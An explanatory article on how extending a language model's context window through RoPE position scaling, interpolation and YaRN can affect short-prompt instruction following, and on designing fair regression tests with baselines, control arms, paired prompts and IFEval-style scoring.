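# Testing whether a longer context window makes a language model worse at short instructions

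## What changes when a model's context window is extended

Context extension changes a trained language model so that it can handle inputs longer than its original window. Developers do this because training on long inputs from the start is expensive. A model that could take in a magazine article can take in a book after extension, but it sometimes answers short requests less well than the original model did. Testing for that loss requires knowing what developers change, because one of the changes affects every prompt, however short.

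### Tokens, windows and two kinds of model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released in 2024, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token in a sample of English text, so a 50-token prompt is about 200 characters, or a couple of sentences.

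A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including both input and output. Meta's first LLaMA models had a window of 2,048 tokens, Llama 2 had 4,096, and Llama 3 began with 8,192. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* has a window of one million.

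Developers make a model in two broad steps. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a large body of raw text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trains the base model on pairs of instructions and good answers. A further round of training on human preferences often follows. The result is a chat model, the kind most people use.

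Attention is the operation that weighs each token against the ones before it. Its computation grows with the square of the training text's length, so a text twice as long takes four times as much computation. Meta's team therefore used long sequences only in the final stages of pre-training.

### Why a model fails beyond its trained length

A model's performance degrades sharply when the input exceeds its context window. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, tested the smallest LLaMA model, which has a 2,048-token window, on books. Its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (lower is better), was 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 4,096, about the same as an untrained model's. The model fails to answer a question at position 3,000 even when the evidence is nearby, at position 2,900.

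The cause is how the model keeps track of position. In every layer, the model computes two vectors from each token, a query and a key, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much the first token draws on the second. That product doesn't depend on word order unless the model adds position information. Most current models add it with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) call the "canonical choice" in *Beyond Real*.

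Each layer divides its attention among several heads, and a head's queries and keys are lists of d numbers. RoPE groups these into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow through an angle that grows with the token's position. For each step along the text, pair i (counting from 0) turns by

θᵢ = b^(−2i/d) radians,

where b is a constant known as the base, 10,000 in the original design. At position m, then, the arrow has turned by m × θᵢ. When the model multiplies a query at position m with a key at position n, the common part of the two rotations cancels and only (m − n) × θᵢ is left. The score depends on how far apart the tokens stand, and not on where in the text they are.

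The pairs of dimensions in RoPE rotate at different speeds. Pair 0 turns one radian per token and completes a full turn about every six tokens, while the last pairs hardly move over thousands of tokens. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many dimensions complete a full turn within the training length. In Llama 2, with a head size of 128 and a training length of 4,096 tokens, the first 92 dimensions do and the last 36 do not. For those 36, inputs longer than 4,096 tokens produce angles that never occurred in training.

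Attention scores can go badly wrong at positions beyond the training length. Chen and colleagues fitted curves of the form that RoPE scores take, keeping them roughly between −1 and 1 over the first 2,048 positions, and found that the same curves could reach values above 8,000 at later positions. Unfamiliar rotation angles are probably not the whole explanation. In *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a small model at 2,048 tokens with no explicit position signal, then ran it on texts of 8,192 tokens. Beyond 2,048 tokens, its attention lost the usual pattern, in which the opening tokens get heavy weight and distant ones get less.

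Training a model on longer text without changing its position-encoding angles extends the context window slowly. Chen and colleagues trained a model this way for more than 10,000 batches, and its effective window grew only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens. Developers therefore change the angles before training on longer text.

### Position scaling

Position scaling changes the RoPE angles so that far positions resemble ones the model was trained on. There are several methods, and they differ in how they affect tokens that are close together.

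Position interpolation, the method of Chen and colleagues, extends a window from L to L′ tokens by replacing each position m with m × L/L′. If a LLaMA model goes from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, position 8,000 gets the angles that used to belong to position 2,000. Without further training, this brought perplexity at 8,192 tokens below 20. But the method also compresses positions at the start of the text, which needed no change. In the LLaMA example, two tokens four places apart now get the rotation that used to mark immediate neighbours. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on how far an interpolated score can stray from the straight line between the scores at two whole positions, which rules out the explosion described above. The bound does not guarantee that a given distance keeps its old score, and they expected a small loss of performance inside the original window because its positions are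 now packed into a much narrower range.

Raising the base slows the pairs unevenly. Pair 0 turns one radian per token whatever the base, and each later pair slows by more than the one before. This is attractive because the model relies on the fast pairs to tell the order of nearby tokens, and interpolation slows those too, as Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues explain in *YaRN* (2023). Raising the base is a common recipe. Liu, Song and colleagues, for example, trained small models at 4,000 tokens with a base of 10,000, then raised it to 500,000 and trained on at 32,000. No formula reliably gives the best value, so developers search for it. In *Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's researchers tried several bases on a test that asks the model to find one planted fact in a long text. They ran the test only at the target length, not on short prompts, and kept the best base for each window: 1.6 million for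 32K and 25.6 million for 128K.

YaRN, the method of Peng and colleagues, adjusts each pair according to its speed. A pair that makes more than 32 full turns within the original window keeps its speed. A pair that makes less than one turn slows by the full factor s = L′/L, as under interpolation, and the pairs in between get a blend of the two. (These thresholds worked for Llama models.) This preserves fine-grained information about the order of neighbouring tokens. YaRN also multiplies the queries and the keys by 0.1 × ln(s) + 1. For a fourfold extension the multiplier is 1.14, and because it acts on both vectors, every attention score grows by about 30 percent. So YaRN too changes the model's computation on a 20-token prompt.

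Llama 3 makes a convenient worked example. Its 8B model (eight billion parameters) splits vectors of 4,096 numbers among 32 heads, which gives d = 128 and 64 pairs per head; the two larger models also come out at 128. The base is 500,000. The middle pair, i = 32, therefore turns by 500,000^(−64/128), or one over the square root of 500,000, which is 0.00141 radians per token. In Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongReD*, the same model goes from 8,192 to 32K tokens with a base of 20 million. The middle pair now turns by 0.00022 radians per token, about 6.3 times less. Here is what each method does to four of the 64 pairs for this fourfold extension, in radians per token:

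| Pair | Original (base 500,000) | Interpolation | Base 20 million | YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.0376 | 0.0094 | 0.0150 | 0.0376 |
| 32 | 0.00141 | 0.00035 | 0.00022 | 0.00038 |
| 48 | 0.000053 | 0.000013 | 0.0000033 | 0.000013 |

The new rotation rates apply to every prompt, whether it has 50 tokens or 100,000. Prompt length does affect which dimension pairs make a difference. Between two tokens 50 places apart, the middle pair used to turn by 0.07 radians and now turns by 0.01, both close to zero. Pair 16 changes much more, from 108 degrees to 43 over the same distance. The pair's contribution to the score follows the cosine of that angle. If a query and a key point the same way before rotation, the pair used to lower their score at this distance (cosine −0.30) and now raises it (0.73). The rest of the network still has the weights it learned under the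 old angles.

Dong and colleagues measured how much this changes the vectors inside the model. They ran the original and the altered Llama-3-8B on 1,000 texts of 8,192 tokens, the full length of the old window. With only the base changed, the average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors was 0.92, where 1 would mean identical directions. A billion tokens of training at 32K raised it to 0.95. With a base of 100 million, for a 128K window, the similarity fell to 0.83, and training raised it to 0.94. These texts are much longer than most chat prompts, so the figures are only a rough guide to the change at 50 tokens. However, several teams have also measured losses on short tests.

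### From scaling to serving

Position scaling is usually the first of four stages. The second is continued pre-training, in which the model trains further on predicting the next word in raw text, mostly long documents such as books and code repositories. Instruction tuning then turns the extended base model into a chat model. Finally, the developer serves the model, which means running it on machines that answer users' requests.

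The amount of continued pre-training varies widely. For the 405B model, the largest in the Llama 3 family, Meta used about 800 billion tokens and raised the window in six stages from 8K to 128K. It counted the model as adapted to a new length once scores on short-context tests had "recovered completely" and the model found every planted fact up to that length. The word "recovered" suggests that those scores dropped at first and that Meta expected this. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) used 40 billion tokens to extend Llama-3-8B's window to 512K. Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's window sixteenfold in 400 training steps.

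Any of the stages could make a model worse at short prompts. Position scaling changes the angles for distances the model had already learned, as with pair 16. Continued pre-training shifts the weights towards long documents, and skills that the new text does not exercise can fade (catastrophic forgetting). Instruction tuning can do harm if long examples crowd out brief requests, or if the model gets less tuning than the original chat model did. (Long-context examples made up 0.11 percent of Meta's own tuning mix for Llama 3 but, at about 38,000 tokens each, about 5 percent of the text.) At the serving stage, software may apply the full scale factor to every request, which Peng and colleagues warn can reduce quality on inputs shorter than the original window.

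Some developers extend the context window after instruction tuning, so the long-text training acts directly on the habits that the tuning instilled. For example, *LongReD* (Dong et al.) examines a model that Gradient AI made by extending Meta's finished chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to 262K tokens.

### Short instructions

Instruction following means doing what the prompt asks, including its constraints on form, length and content. A short prompt is an input that fits well inside the original model's window. For Llama 3 that could mean a page or two of text, but the typical case is much smaller:

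- "Write a two-sentence apology to a customer whose parcel came late. Don't offer a refund."
- "Suggest five names for a grey cat, in alphabetical order, names only."

A model fails the first request if it adds a third sentence or promises a refund, and the second if it explains why Ash is a good name. Neither request requires much knowledge, so a model can get worse at both while still answering exam questions as well as before.

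How much such a loss matters depends on who uses the model. People who type to a chatbot usually write short prompts. *Denoising Surface* (2026), a paper on the cost of serving models, reports a median prompt length of 42 tokens in both LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, two public collections of conversations. The means are higher, about 100 and 208 tokens respectively, because a few prompts are very long.

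In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests that one commercial platform handled between April 2025 and April 2026, and found a median input in the thousands of tokens every month. Inputs are this long partly because each new chat turn resends the earlier conversation, so a one-line question late in a long exchange counts as a long input. Coding agents, which work through a task in many small steps, are the extreme case. In logs from the University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab*, the median step carries over 126,000 tokens of earlier context for Anthropic's Claude and 116,000 for OpenAI's Codex, and adds fewer than 900 new ones.

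A loss confined to 50-token prompts might never show in a coding agent, but it would affect the typical opening request to a chat assistant. The commercial requests that Nixon and colleagues logged fall somewhere between. They average about 5,800 input tokens, but a minority of very long ones pulls that average up, so probably half or more would have fit inside Llama 3's original 8,192-token window. Requests of that size gain nothing from context extension, but they are still subject to any loss it causes.

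## Choosing the models and prompts to compare

To find out whether extending the context window made a model worse at short instructions, a tester gives the same prompts to two models and compares their scores. The result depends on which models the tester picks, their stage of training, and the length of the prompts. Published studies make these choices differently, so two teams can both report that short-context performance did not drop even though they tested quite different things.

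### The baseline

The baseline is the model that a tester compares the extended model with. In *Scaling Instruction-Tuned LLMs to Million-Token Contexts via Hierarchical Synthetic Data Generation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) used two baselines. They extended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with a 128K-token window, to one million tokens by training it on questions and answers about books. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers school and university subjects, their model scored 65.1 percent, compared with 68.2 for the original Llama model and 60.5 for a million-token model from Gradient AI. Their model was therefore 3.1 points below the original and 4.6 points above Gradient AI's.

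Most people want to know whether extending a model's context window made it worse, which can only be tested by comparing it with the original model. Comparing it with another long-context model helps someone who needs a million tokens and has to choose between two products, but it is a poor test for regression, because a model that got worse can still beat one that got even worse. In this case, the other model was also built from a different original. Gradient AI extended the older Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which He and colleagues did not test, so their results don't show how much of Gradient AI's low score came from extension.

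*LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024) used a third kind of baseline, an extended model tuned only on short instructions. Bai and colleagues started with base models with 4K or 8K windows, raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to 2,000,000, and continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens to reach a 64K window. They then tuned several copies of one of the extended models, ChatGLM3-6B, on ShareGPT conversations. The baseline copy got no long examples, and the others got 5,000 or 10,000 examples of 8K to 64K tokens each. The copies scored about the same on short chat questions, and Bai and colleagues concluded that long instruction data does not hurt short-context ability.

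That conclusion is sound for the long instruction data, but the comparison didn't test the earlier steps. Every copy had the new position settings and the 10 billion tokens of extra pre-training. If those changes had made the model worse at short prompts, all the copies would have been worse, and their scores would still have matched. To detect this, the team would have needed one more model, ChatGLM3-6B with its 8K window, tuned on the same ShareGPT conversations.

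Sometimes the original model isn't available outside the company. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that Yandex trained from scratch on 17.5 trillion tokens, put through two context-extension stages, and then trained further on reasoning and on using software tools. Yandex released only the final version. The original is an internal checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training), so only Yandex can measure what the two extension stages did. Outsiders can compare the finished model only with other finished models, which raises the same problem as Gradient AI's model.

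### Before or after instruction tuning

Gao and colleagues at Princeton built ProLong by extending Llama-3-8B to a 512K context window. They test the model on short tasks before instruction tuning and on long tasks after it, and give a reason for each choice.

Their short tasks are five common benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. Running these before tuning allows a direct comparison between the extended base model and the original base model, which differ only in the extension.

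Testing models before tuning gave a misleading picture of their performance on long tasks. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 5 billion tokens and tested it at several points during training, both as it was and after tuning on UltraChat, a public set of chat conversations. On two tasks, answering questions from retrieved documents and ranking documents by relevance, the models improved steadily with more training, but the improvement was clear only after tuning. Untuned models failed completely at two other tasks, answering questions about a whole book and summarising legal documents, because these require a model that follows instructions. Tuning did not make the results much noisier, as the spread between two training runs stayed about the same.

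For a similar reason, the test of instruction following has to come after instruction tuning. A base model asked for five cat names may write another request in the same style. That failure wouldn't show whether extending the context window made the model worse, because the original base model would fail the same way.

Testers usually get around this by putting worked examples in the prompt. Yandex asks base models factual questions after showing them five solved ones. Examples can make a large difference. In Yandex's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base solved 38.1 percent of a set of programming problems with one example in the prompt, and close to none without examples. The sampling settings differed too, so the example may not explain the whole gap. But a model that has just seen five one-line answers will probably give a one-line answer whether or not it understood the words "names only".

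Another reason to wait is that extension and tuning can interact, so a loss may appear only after tuning. Gao and colleagues varied the share of long documents in the extra pre-training. Before tuning, models trained on more long text were better at recalling facts from a long input and at answering from retrieved documents. After tuning, the models trained on the most long text did much worse. Gao and colleagues suspect that a model specialised in long text is a poor starting point for ordinary tuning. They saw this on long tasks, and it may not carry over to short instructions, but testing only base models would not show whether it does.

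Both models have to be at the same stage of training. In one of the Princeton experiments, the extended base model averaged 65.5 on the five short benchmarks, slightly below the original's 66.0, and after tuning it reached 67.5. Comparing the tuned extended model with the untuned original would show a gain of 1.5 points and hide the small loss. The tuning data should match as well. When Yandex compares base models from several companies on tool use, it first gives them all the same instruction tuning. The comparison is simpler when a developer extends a finished chat model, as He and colleagues did, because the original and the extended model can both follow instructions from the start.

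### The control arm

Further training can make a model worse at following short instructions even when the context window stays the same. Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 general instruction examples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Li did not change the position settings or add long documents, but the model's score on IFEval, a set of 541 short prompts whose constraints a program can check, still fell from 71.2 to 57.1 percent. If Li had also extended the window in the same run, readers could easily have blamed the extension for the whole 14-point drop.

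A control arm guards against this mistake. It is a copy of the original model that gets further training on short text only, with the original position settings. The number of training tokens, the learning rate and the instruction tuning should match those of the extended model. Trainers usually pack many short documents into one long sequence to use their hardware efficiently, and without precautions each document can then draw on the ones before it. The control's sequences should therefore stay within the original window, or the trainer should block attention between documents, as Gao and colleagues do.

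Here is a full set of models for one experiment:

| Model | Position settings | Further pre-training | Instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | None | The developer's own |
| Retuned original | Old | None | Same as the extended model |
| Control arm | Old | Same number of tokens, short documents only | Same as the extended model |
| Extended | New | Long and short documents | Same as the extended model |

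The difference between the original and the retuned original is the effect of the new instruction data. The difference between the retuned original and the control arm is the effect of further pre-training in general. The difference between the control arm and the extended model is the effect of extension, which combines new positions and long documents. A tester who wants to separate those two can add a copy of the original with new position settings and no further training. That copy takes almost no work to make, but it shows the settings at their worst, before the model has adapted to them.

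Published studies rarely include every row. Gao and colleagues include a retuned original, which is Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the same UltraChat tuning as ProLong but no long-context training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the untouched model scored 68.5, the retuned one 60.7 and ProLong 58.9. So 7.8 of the 9.6 points that ProLong seems to have lost come with the change of tuning data. But the retuned model skipped ProLong's 40 billion tokens of further pre-training, so we can't tell from its score whether the last 1.8 points are due to the new positions, the long documents, or simply more training.

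Compute is probably one reason why control arms are rare. ProLong's first 20 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 64K, took 2,200 hours on H100 chips, and the next 20 billion, in sequences of up to 512K, took 12,200. At the rate of the first stage, 40 billion tokens of short text would take about 4,400 hours, nearly a third of the time the extension itself took. A tester without that much compute, or without the training data, can still show that a loss exists but can't explain it.

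### Settings to hold fixed

The same model can score differently on the same prompt if the software settings around it change, so the tester should write down these settings before the first run and keep them the same for both models. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026), a paper on reading very long inputs with less computation, gives a good example. For its document tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, it lists the 14 tasks, the input length limit (31,500 tokens, with the middle cut out of anything longer), the maximum answer length, the tasks that use a chat template, the sampling method and the position settings.

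A chat template is fixed text that wraps each message and marks who is speaking. A model tuned with one template may do worse with another, or with none. In the Qwen3-4B tests, nine tasks use the template and five don't, following that benchmark's official code.

**Sampling.** At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling at a higher temperature picks less likely tokens more often. Greedy decoding is simpler for a comparison because a rerun gives nearly the same answer. But if users get sampled answers, the tester should also run each prompt several times at the same settings users have.

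Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before they answer, and this setting matters at least as much as the temperature. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B maths problems on their own and again after a long irrelevant text. The irrelevant text shortened the model's responses by 19 percent with thinking off and its reasoning by 53 percent with thinking on. Because context length affects the two modes so differently, a test that lets only one model think can't separate the effect of the mode from the difference between the models.

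Precision is the number of bits used to store each of a model's weights. People who run models often round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory, and rounding alone can change a model's answers. If the original model runs at 16 bits and the extended model at 4, any difference in their answers could come from the rounding, the longer context window, or both.

The original model should run with its own position settings, with no scaling. In the Qwen3-4B tests, every prompt fits within the length the model was trained on, so the baseline runs without YaRN, which would have handicapped it needlessly. The extended model should run with whatever settings its users get, even on short prompts. If the real service leaves scaling on for short prompts, turning it off would test a configuration that users never get.

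### Paired prompt sets

Most long-context tests use different tasks from short-context tests. If a model scores 80 on short chat questions and 60 on book summaries, the summaries may be harder. A paired prompt set avoids this problem because each prompt has a short and a long version with the same task and correct answer.

The standard example is the set of prompts built to study length in *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024). It has three true-or-false tasks with 100 questions each, and every question depends on two facts. For example, the facts might be that A is younger than B and that C is younger than A, and the question might be whether C is younger than B. The names are random, so a model can't answer from memory. Levy and colleagues expanded each fact into a paragraph of about 125 tokens, then added text around the two paragraphs to reach roughly 250, 500, 1,000,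 2,000 and 3,000 tokens. The question and answer stayed the same at every length.

"Same Task, More Tokens" tested five models from 2023, including GPT-4. Average accuracy fell from 92 percent on the minimal text to 68 percent at 3,000 tokens, although all the models could read much longer inputs. Some of the errors were failures to follow instructions. The prompts asked for "True" or "False", and as they got longer, some models more often answered with neither. Models told to reason before answering also began to answer first.

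The same method works for instructions:

1. Write a short prompt whose answer a program can check. For the grey cat, the program counts five lines, checks the alphabetical order and rejects any extra text.
2. Confirm that the original model passes most of the short prompts. If it passes only a third of them, there is little room to see it get worse.
3. Add text until the prompt reaches each target length, and leave the instruction word for word as it was.
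4. Make one set of long versions with unrelated text, such as a chapter of a novel, and another with related text, such as an article on the history of cats. Neither may contradict the instruction or change the right answer.
5. Put the instruction before the added text in some versions and after it in others.
6. Score every version with the same program.

Adding text to short prompts is safer than cutting long ones, because adding text can't remove the answer. Testers who cut usually remove the middle, partly because models are known to use the middle of a long input less reliably. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) explains that this is a mistake because many tests deliberately put the answer in the middle, so the cut version may be impossible to solve.

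#### What to add

The kind of text added to lengthen a prompt changes the results. Levy and colleagues tried three kinds: repeats of the two key paragraphs, paragraphs from other questions in the same set, and book passages. Accuracy fell with length even when they only repeated the key paragraphs, which left nothing irrelevant to read and nothing to search for. They expected book passages to be easier to ignore than paragraphs from other questions, but in most cases the book passages lowered accuracy more.

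Newer models also react to added text, some of them strongly. Rodionov and colleagues put a long passage from Shakespeare's plays in front of hard science questions. Accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 78.3 to 57.6 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview stayed at 89.6 percent. Even a small amount of text had an effect in a separate test, where they cut off the last 64 tokens of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and let it continue. The model finished reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21 percent of the time when the problem stood alone, 26 percent with 128 tokens of irrelevant text in front, and 46 percent with 16,000. A short prompt in a paired set should therefore contain only the request.

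*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) lengthens the prompts for a Korean spelling task to between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens by adding unrelated Korean prose, English translations, strings of symbols, or numbered lists. Google's Gemini models gave similar results with all four kinds of text, but some other models did much worse with the English text. A tester who uses only one kind might blame length for a problem that comes from, say, a switch of language. Two or three kinds are enough to notice this, and both models should get exactly the same ones.

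#### Where the instruction stands

In most real long prompts, the instruction comes at the start or the end. *LIFBench* (2024), which tests instruction following on inputs of thousands of tokens, always puts a short description first, then a long list or document, and the instruction last. This is probably the easiest arrangement. Levy and colleagues found that accuracy was often highest when the key paragraphs came last, and *LongIns* (2024) has a similar result for instructions. Its prompts contain many questions and run from 256 to 16,384 tokens. Models did better when the instruction was repeated before each question than when it appeared once at the start. Even with repetition, GPT-4o's score fell from 76.3 at 256 tokens to 51.2 at 16,384.

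*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports that in lists of up to ten instructions, the ones in the middle did no worse than the first or the last. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but a list of ten instructions is short, so even the first is close to the end of the prompt. The two results are consistent if performance depends on an instruction's distance from the end of the prompt rather than its position in the list.

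Distance may also affect some kinds of instruction more than others, but the evidence conflicts. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), models kept including required elements in their replies but gradually began to break prohibitions over conversations of up to 25 turns. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) combines an IFEval instruction with another task in a single prompt and reports almost the reverse. Models followed rules such as "use no commas" nearly perfectly but often left out a required closing phrase, especially when the other task involved long news articles. The difference may come from the format. In a conversation, the model's context includes its earlier replies, and each one that contains the required element serves as a reminder that a single prompt lacks. Until someone tests this properly, a paired set should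 include things to add, things to avoid and things to do at the end of the answer, with a separate score for each.

#### Ready-made sets

Two recent prompt sets apply this method to instructions. Li's Long-IFEval keeps the wording of all 541 IFEval prompts, adds essay text to bring them to between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, and uses the original checking program. The unmodified Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed 71.2 percent of the short prompts and 41.4 percent of the long ones, although 32,000 tokens is a quarter of its context window. Li also moves the instruction into the system prompt, the part of the input where a developer sets general rules, which may explain some of the drop.

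Li's figures also show why each pair needs a short prompt. The copy that Li tuned with LoRA lost 14 points on the short prompts but fewer than 7 on the long ones, so testing only the long prompts would have shown less than half of the drop.

The other set is IHEval-Long, from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026). Each case has a system instruction, a later user message that conflicts with it, and a program that checks whether the model obeyed the system instruction. The long versions add harmless chat turns between the system instruction and the conflicting message. This is closer to how people use chatbots, where inputs usually grow as the conversation continues. However, the set tests which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, and a model could do well on that and still write three sentences when asked for a two-sentence apology.

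### Three length bands

A paired set needs prompts in three bands of length, and the original model's window decides where they lie. For Llama-3-8B, with its 8,192 tokens, they might be:

- **Well inside the window:** 20 to 1,000 tokens. Most opening requests to a chatbot are in this range, and it is where a regression on short prompts would appear.
- **Near the edge:** 6,000 to 7,500 tokens, leaving room for the answer.
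- **Beyond the window:** 16,000 tokens and more. Here the test is whether extension worked at all.

The two outer bands can give opposite results for the same model, and the band just inside the edge of the window should be scored separately from both. The original model can still process the whole prompt in that band, so the comparison is fair. But its performance may already have dropped, as Levy and colleagues' results at 3,000 tokens suggest, and an extended model trained on long documents may do better. If the tester groups these prompts with 50-token ones as short, the extended model's gain near the edge can cancel its loss on the 50-token prompts.

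The original model's score is close to meaningless on inputs longer than its context window. In *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples*, Zhang, Li and Liu (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has a 4,096-token window, on short and long versions of two tasks: summarising government reports and finding a particular line in a text. The short versions fit within the window and the long ones had more than 8,092 tokens. The original model scored 30.8 and 76 on the short versions but zero on both long ones, which even a quite bad extended model would beat.

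Zhang and colleagues extended the model to 16,384 tokens and trained it on long examples of each task. Its score on short reports rose from 30.8 to 38.2, but its score on short line-finding fell from 76 to 10. They attribute the drop to too little training, because the answers in that task are only a few tokens long and the model learns only from the answers. The extended model scored just 2 on long line-finding, so in this case even a long-only test would have revealed a problem. But the size of the loss was visible only on the short prompts, where the original model had done well.

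Zhang and colleagues' "short" prompts could still be ten pages long, and other teams use the word in other ways:

| Study | Original window | What the team tested as short |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 8K | Five capability benchmarks, mostly multiple choice |
| Bai and colleagues | 8K and 4K | Chat questions and four capability benchmarks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4K | Reports and line-finding tasks of up to 4,096 tokens |
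| He and colleagues | 128K | Document tasks of about 10,000 tokens |

The last row is the most surprising. He and colleagues cite LongBench, a collection of question-answering, summarising and similar tasks on long documents, as evidence of "robust short-context performance", though they call its tasks medium-context when describing their method. Their million-token model averaged 46.4 on it, against 48.1 for the original. Zhang and colleagues use LongBench to measure long-context performance, and *Recursive Sparse Attention* lists it under long-document tasks.

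He and colleagues have a point, since 10,000 tokens is only about 8 percent of a 128K window. But a prompt of that length would not fit into the original Llama 3, so a claim about short prompts should include the number of tokens and the size of the original window. LongBench can't show whether a model still writes a two-sentence apology when asked, because its prompts are hundreds of times longer than a typical chat request and its tasks mostly test whether a model finds and uses information in a document.

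### The two-by-two comparison

With two models and two lengths, a tester has four scores. Suppose the original model has an 8,192-token window, the short prompts have about 50 tokens, and their long versions about 7,000, so that both models can read everything. These scores are invented, and each is the percentage of prompts whose instructions the model followed:

| | Short prompts | Long prompts | Average |
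|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Extended model | 77 | 74 | 75.5 |
| Change | −3 | +4 | +0.5 |

The extended model scores 3 points lower on short prompts, but its average goes up by half a point. A developer who reports only the average could truthfully say that the extended model follows instructions slightly better.

Another common summary is the gap between short and long prompts, which shrinks from 10 points to 3. Of that 7-point reduction, 4 points come from the model getting better at long prompts and 3 from it getting worse at short ones. A smaller gap alone doesn't show improvement, since a model could close the gap entirely by dropping to 70 on both.

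The plain average also gives long and short prompts equal weight, as if users sent the same number of each. If 90 percent of prompts are short, the original model's weighted score is 79 and the extended model's is 76.7, a loss of 2.3 points. The two models score the same when four in seven prompts, about 57 percent, are short. A company that knows its own mix of prompts can work out which model scores higher for its users, but it can't tell this from a benchmark average alone.

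Adding the control arm shows how much of the loss is due to extension. Suppose the control scores 78 on short prompts and 69 on long ones. Then further training alone accounts for 2 of the 3 points lost on short prompts, and extension accounts for the other 1. On long prompts, extension adds 5 points, including 1 that offsets the loss from further training. The developer should look first at the training data, since shrinking the window again would recover only a third of the loss on short prompts.

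## Testing whether short instructions are still followed

To compare an original model with its extended version, testers count the short prompts that each one followed. They can check each answer with a short program that applies a rule from the prompt, such as a word limit, or have another language model (the judge) read the answer and grade it. The program gives the same verdict every time, but it can only check requirements that someone can write as a rule. The judge can grade any answer, but its grades vary and often favor longer answers. A test for regression needs both methods because the same change in training can raise a model's score under one and lower it under the other.

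### Tests that a program checks

The best-known test of this kind is IFEval. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, chose 25 types of instruction that a program can verify and wrote 541 prompts around them. The types fall into these groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keywords | Include a word, use it a set number of times, avoid it |
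| Length | A number of words, sentences or paragraphs |
| Format | Bullet points, a title, marked sections, JSON |
| Content | A postscript, placeholders in square brackets |
| Language, case, punctuation | Answer only in Hindi, use only lower case, use no commas |
| Start and end | Close with an exact phrase, put the whole answer in quotation marks |
| Combination | Repeat the request before answering, give two different answers |

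Each prompt is an ordinary request with one to three of these instructions added. Because random combinations can contradict each other, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to filter out the illogical ones and reword the rest, then edited the prompts by hand. The rewording matters because a test that always phrased an instruction the same way would partly measure whether a model knows that phrasing.

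#### Strict and loose scoring

Suppose a prompt asks for an email that ends with "See you in June", and the model prints those words in bold. The bold formatting adds asterisks to the raw text, so the email fails the exact comparison used under the strict rule, although most people would accept it. Under the loose rule, the program runs the same check on eight versions of the answer: the original, and every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. If any version passes, the answer passes.

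Under the loose rule, an answer can pass despite harmless decoration, such as the opening line "Sure, here it is:". But some real failures can pass too, such as an answer that is ten words over its limit until the program removes the first line. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the loose score to supplement the strict one.

Strict scoring is the better main measure for short instructions, because a user who wrote "names only" does not want an opening line. The loose score helps explain a drop in the strict score. If only the extended model's strict score falls, the model has probably started to add formatting or framing lines. If both scores fall, it is breaking the constraints.

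#### Scoring per prompt and per instruction

Testers can count instructions or whole prompts. Here are three prompts with one, two and two instructions:

1. Describe Lisbon without using commas.
2. Write an apology to a customer in exactly two sentences, and don't use the word "refund".
3. Suggest names for a grey cat in exactly five bullet points, all in lower case.

If a model gets everything right except that its apology has three sentences, it has followed four of five instructions but only two of three prompts in full. It scores 80 percent per instruction and 67 percent per prompt.

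A second mistake would lower the score per instruction to 60 percent. The score per prompt would be 67 percent if that mistake were the word "refund" in the same apology, but 33 percent if it were a capital letter in the list of cat names. The score per prompt is closer to what a user experiences, since an apology with one broken rule still needs rewriting. The score per instruction is useful for finding out which kind of rule the model breaks, because a tester can split it by group.

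On the same answers, GPT-4 scored 76.9 percent per prompt and 83.6 percent per instruction under the strict rule, and 79.3 and 85.4 percent under the loose rule. Because these scores differ by up to 8.5 points, a tester must use the same one for both models and report which it was.

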